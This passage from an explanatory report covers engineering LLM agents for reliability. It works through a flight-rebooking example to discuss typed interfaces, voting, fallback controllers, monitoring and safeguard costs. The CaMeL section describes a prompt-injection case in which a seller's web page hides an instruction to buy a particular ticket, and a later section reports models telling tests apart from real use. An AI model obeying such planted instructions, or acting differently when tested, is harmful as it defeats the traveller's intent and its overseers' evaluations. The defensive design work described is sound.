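A typed interface specifies what one component may pass to another, and software rejects anything else. A contract adds conditions that must hold before and after a call. If the rebooking agent's interfaces required a time zone with every arrival time, the planner would not have mistaken Lisbon time for Geneva time. A contract for the payment tool could require that the fare is within the traveller's limit before payment and that the airline has a reservation afterwards.

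Nowaczyk recommends a gateway between the planner and the tools that checks each proposed call against such rules. The planner then gets either a completed action or an error message it can use to correct the call. He also recommends making requests idempotent, so that repeating one has no further effect. The executor gives each payment a unique number, and the airline recognises a second request with that number as a repeat. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes saving the number before sending the request, so that a replacement executor can use it if the first one crashes. This prevents a second ticket only if the airline's system recognises the number; otherwise, someone has to compare the records.

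Typed interfaces stopped most of the integration faults that Paul and Nandy injected, but Rahman's experiment showed that a format check can pass output based on damaged evidence. *AURA* (2026) reports similar trouble with a diagnostic agent in use. Its language models invented identifiers, and guessed at the number of user sessions, which inflated the severity scores. A type check would accept both errors, because an invented identifier can have the correct format and a wrong count is still a number. Looking up each identifier in the database would catch the invented ones, and counting sessions in ordinary code would avoid the guesses. The agent's developers concluded that every point where model output enters the system needs a defensive layer.

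Strict interfaces need maintenance. If the airline introduces a new type of fare, an outdated schema may reject valid flights. Nowaczyk lists integration complexity and the need to manage tool versions as drawbacks of sending each subtask to a specialised tool.

### Voting among agents

Patel and colleagues claim that their voting system, the Six Sigma Agent, reduces a 5% error rate to 3.4 errors per million actions by using up to 13 voters. They present this as a result from three business applications, but they state in an appendix that the error rates follow directly from the binomial formula, and they don't report the number of trials. Showing by testing that errors are this rare would take about 880,000 consecutive actions without an error. The published figure also doesn't match the formula, which gives about 1.0 error per million for 13 voters.

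The paper's own estimate of shared errors also contradicts the claim. If $p$ is each voter's error rate, $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the error rate of a vote with independent errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between voters' errors, the paper bounds the error rate of the vote by

$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\, p$$

Patel and colleagues put the correlation $\rho$ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With $p = 0.05$, the last term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. The inequality guarantees the target for 13 voters only if the correlation is below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues say that 11 voters could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but they appear to have made an algebra mistake when rearranging the inequality.

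The published voting procedure can also accept a wrong answer too early. It starts with five voters and adds more only if the largest group of matching answers has less than 60% of the votes. Three matching wrong answers make up 60%, so the system accepts them and never uses the other eight voters. If wrong votes match, as the formula conservatively assumes, this happens about 1,160 times per million, even when errors are independent.

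Voting may still be worthwhile. With a correlation of 0.08, the same bound gives an error rate of about 0.5% for five voters, a tenth of the rate for one. Thirteen voters would lower it only to 0.4%, so a developer would probably gain more from a different kind of check than from eight more votes. Using one model for every vote is riskier, because agents built on the same model often failed together in experiments that Pan, Hong and Xie cite. The agents should also vote only on which flight to buy and leave the purchase to a single executor, or each of the five may buy a ticket.

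### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers who cannot verify a complex controller can sometimes verify a simple one that takes over when needed. Lui Sha developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller normally runs the system while a simpler, well-tested one stands by. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Sha cited as an example the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747. Runtime assurance is the broader name for designs that monitor a complex component and override it in this way.

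Suppose the complex controller drives a car at speed $v$, the simple one can only brake at a rate $b$, and the decision module checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every $\tau$ seconds. The simple controller has to take over while that distance is still at least

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with $b = 8$ m/s² and $\tau = 0.1$ seconds, $d$ is 27 metres. If the brakes and the measurement are sound, and the obstacle was more than 27 metres away when the module first detected it, the car will stop in time. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the complex controller does, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

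Safety still depends on everything the decision module and the simple controller use. If the sensor overstates the distance to the obstacle by five metres, the car could hit it at 32 km/h. Using the same perception software for both controllers would bring back much of the original risk.

Some of the best field evidence comes from a system that the US Air Force began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if the pilot doesn't react, rolls it upright and pulls it up. The system is credited with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions, and they delayed the manoeuvre until the last moment to avoid false alarms. The delay works because the aircraft's motion is predictable enough to calculate when the last moment is.

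A language-model agent rarely has such a calculation. In Nowaczyk's untested design for a diagnosis agent, a supervisor responds to a failed check by stopping all actions and calling a person, or by applying a reversible limit to the vehicle. Stopping is usually safe before a payment, but less safe between cancelling the old ticket and buying the new one. The developer therefore has to order the steps so that there is always a safe stopping point, for instance by reserving the new seat first. Fallbacks can also be unsafe, as in the case of the Cruise taxi, where pulling over was meant to be the cautious response.

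### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A supervisor that looks for dangerous actions may miss one if a hidden instruction makes it look like part of the task. CaMeL, a defence that researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in 2025, instead limits what untrusted text can influence.

CaMeL divides an agent's work between two models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as a web page, and extracts the values the program needs, but cannot call tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted recipients. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy.

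For the traveller, the program might search for flights, extract each fare and arrival time, and buy the cheapest ticket that meets the limits. A dishonest seller's page could still contain an instruction to buy a particular ticket, but the model that writes the program would never read it, so the instruction could not add a purchase. A policy could also stop the program from sending passport details to an address found on the page.

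The guarantee covers the program's sequence of actions and the data flows that the policies restrict, but not the accuracy of the data. If the page understates the fare, the program may choose the wrong flight, although a contract on the payment tool could catch the difference. The guarantee also depends on correct policies and a correct interpreter, both of which are new components.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while exposed to attacks hidden in the data, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens. Some of the lost tasks are hard to avoid with this design, because the planner must write its program without reading the data. If the traveller says "do whatever the airline's email tells me to do", the next action depends on text that CaMeL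 keeps from the planner. Fixed workflows also make agents less adaptable, but here the developers measured the loss.

A less restrictive option is an independent gate that checks every action with outside effects against the user's permissions. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that the gate should use the original authorisation instead of a summary passed between agents. They cite experiments in which violations increased with the number of handoffs in some hierarchies, even though the agents completed more tasks. Such a gate can enforce the €300 limit, but a malicious page could still lead the agent to choose a bad €290 flight.

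### Testing and monitoring the whole configuration

These measures work within a particular configuration of model, prompts, tools, memory and harness. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that evidence of reliability may no longer apply when any of these changes, so developers should retest whatever the change affects. The developers of *AURA* keep old versions of their prompts and compare new results with past ones before upgrading a model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues found that prompts, harnesses and tests often become so closely fitted to one model that a newer one breaks the agent. Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones, which protects existing workflows but gives them more configurations to maintain.

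Retesting is also the only way to tell which change caused an improvement or a decline. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a team of programming agents whose model, prompts, skills and infrastructure all changed during its deployment, so its developers cannot separate the effects of those changes. Changing one thing at a time would help, but it takes longer and can miss harm caused by a combination of changes, as with Claude Code's brevity instruction.

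The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tests before release could also miss dangerous capabilities, because models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations after release, because an agent's surroundings can change even if the agent does not.

Releasing an update gradually limits the damage from faults that tests miss. Suppose an airline's agent handles 1,000 cancellations a day, an update raises its error rate from 1% to 2%, and errors take four days to be discovered. If every customer gets the update at once, it causes about 40 extra errors before anyone notices. If only 5% of customers get it, it causes about two. But the airline would then see about four errors in 200 cancellations instead of the expected two, and that difference could easily be chance. It would take about 800 cancellations,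 or 16 days at this rate, for the increase to stand out. A slow release is therefore useful for limiting faults that do serious harm or take a long time to appear, but it is a poor way to detect a small decline in reliability.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* points out that an update can also reach an agent in the middle of a task. A new planner might misread notes that the old one left in memory. Developers can avoid this by letting each agent finish its task on the version it started with.

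After release, ordinary monitoring shows whether each component responds, how fast, and with how many errors. A silent failure passes all of these checks, so someone also has to check the content of the outputs. In two of the interview cases, a language model scores the agent's answers, and experts review those with low scores plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose experts check a random 50 of each day's 1,000 bookings. If a fault makes 20% of bookings wrong, they will see about ten bad ones on the first day. If only one booking in 1,000 is wrong, they will typically wait weeks to see the first. Random sampling therefore finds widespread silent failures quickly, but rare ones need targeted checks.

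Developers need records of the intermediate steps to find the source of a bad output. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a system whose users complained that it missed obvious information. Until its developers recorded each step, they couldn't tell whether it was searching for the wrong things, choosing poor sources or suffering tool failures. Sometimes the records don't match what the system is doing. *RecSys Factory* (2026) reports that an agent working inside a company's recommendation software revealed places where a configuration table and the running system had silently diverged. A monitor that read only the table would have missed these differences.

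### When a safeguard is worth its complexity

Every measure above adds something that can fail. A schema can go out of date, voters can agree on a mistake, and a monitor can time out. A recovery procedure may also share a weakness with the system it is meant to restore. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a recovery procedure that passes its test but depends on credentials whose theft would also destroy the means of recovery.

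Whether a safeguard is worthwhile depends on the cost of the errors as well as their number. Let $p$ be the share of actions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that the safeguard catches and prevents, and $L$ the loss from each. Let $f$ be the share of correct actions it wrongly stops, at a cost of $A$ each. Let $g$ be the chance that it causes a new failure, at a cost of $G$, and let $K$ be the cost of running it once. The safeguard is worth adding if

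$$p\,c\,L > (1-p)\,f A + g\,G + K$$

Suppose 5% of the rebooking agent's choices are wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of them. The monitor also stops 10% of correct choices, each of which costs the traveller a €5 phone call. In 1% of cases it causes a fault that costs €50, and each check costs €0.05. On average, the monitor costs about €1.03 per check. If a wrong flight costs €300, it prevents €12 of losses per check and is worth having. If it checks only whether the traveller got an aisle seat, and a wrong seat costs €5, it prevents €0.20 of losses per check, which is less than it costs.

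A second monitor has fewer wrong flights left to catch. If it costs the same as the first and reads the same memory, it might catch only a tenth of them and save €0.30 per check, which is less than it costs. If it reads the airline's own record instead and catches 80% of them, it saves €2.40 per check. Both options add about the same amount of software, so the difference in savings comes from the data they depend on.

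In this calculation, detecting an error helps only if it leads to a correction, as Xie and colleagues found with their governance layer. A developer can measure $c$ and $f$ by planting errors and checking correct bookings, but $g$ is harder to estimate because a safeguard's own failures may appear only under unusual conditions, as with Waymo's confirmation requests during the power cut. A low $g$ in ordinary tests is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will work when many agents need it at once.
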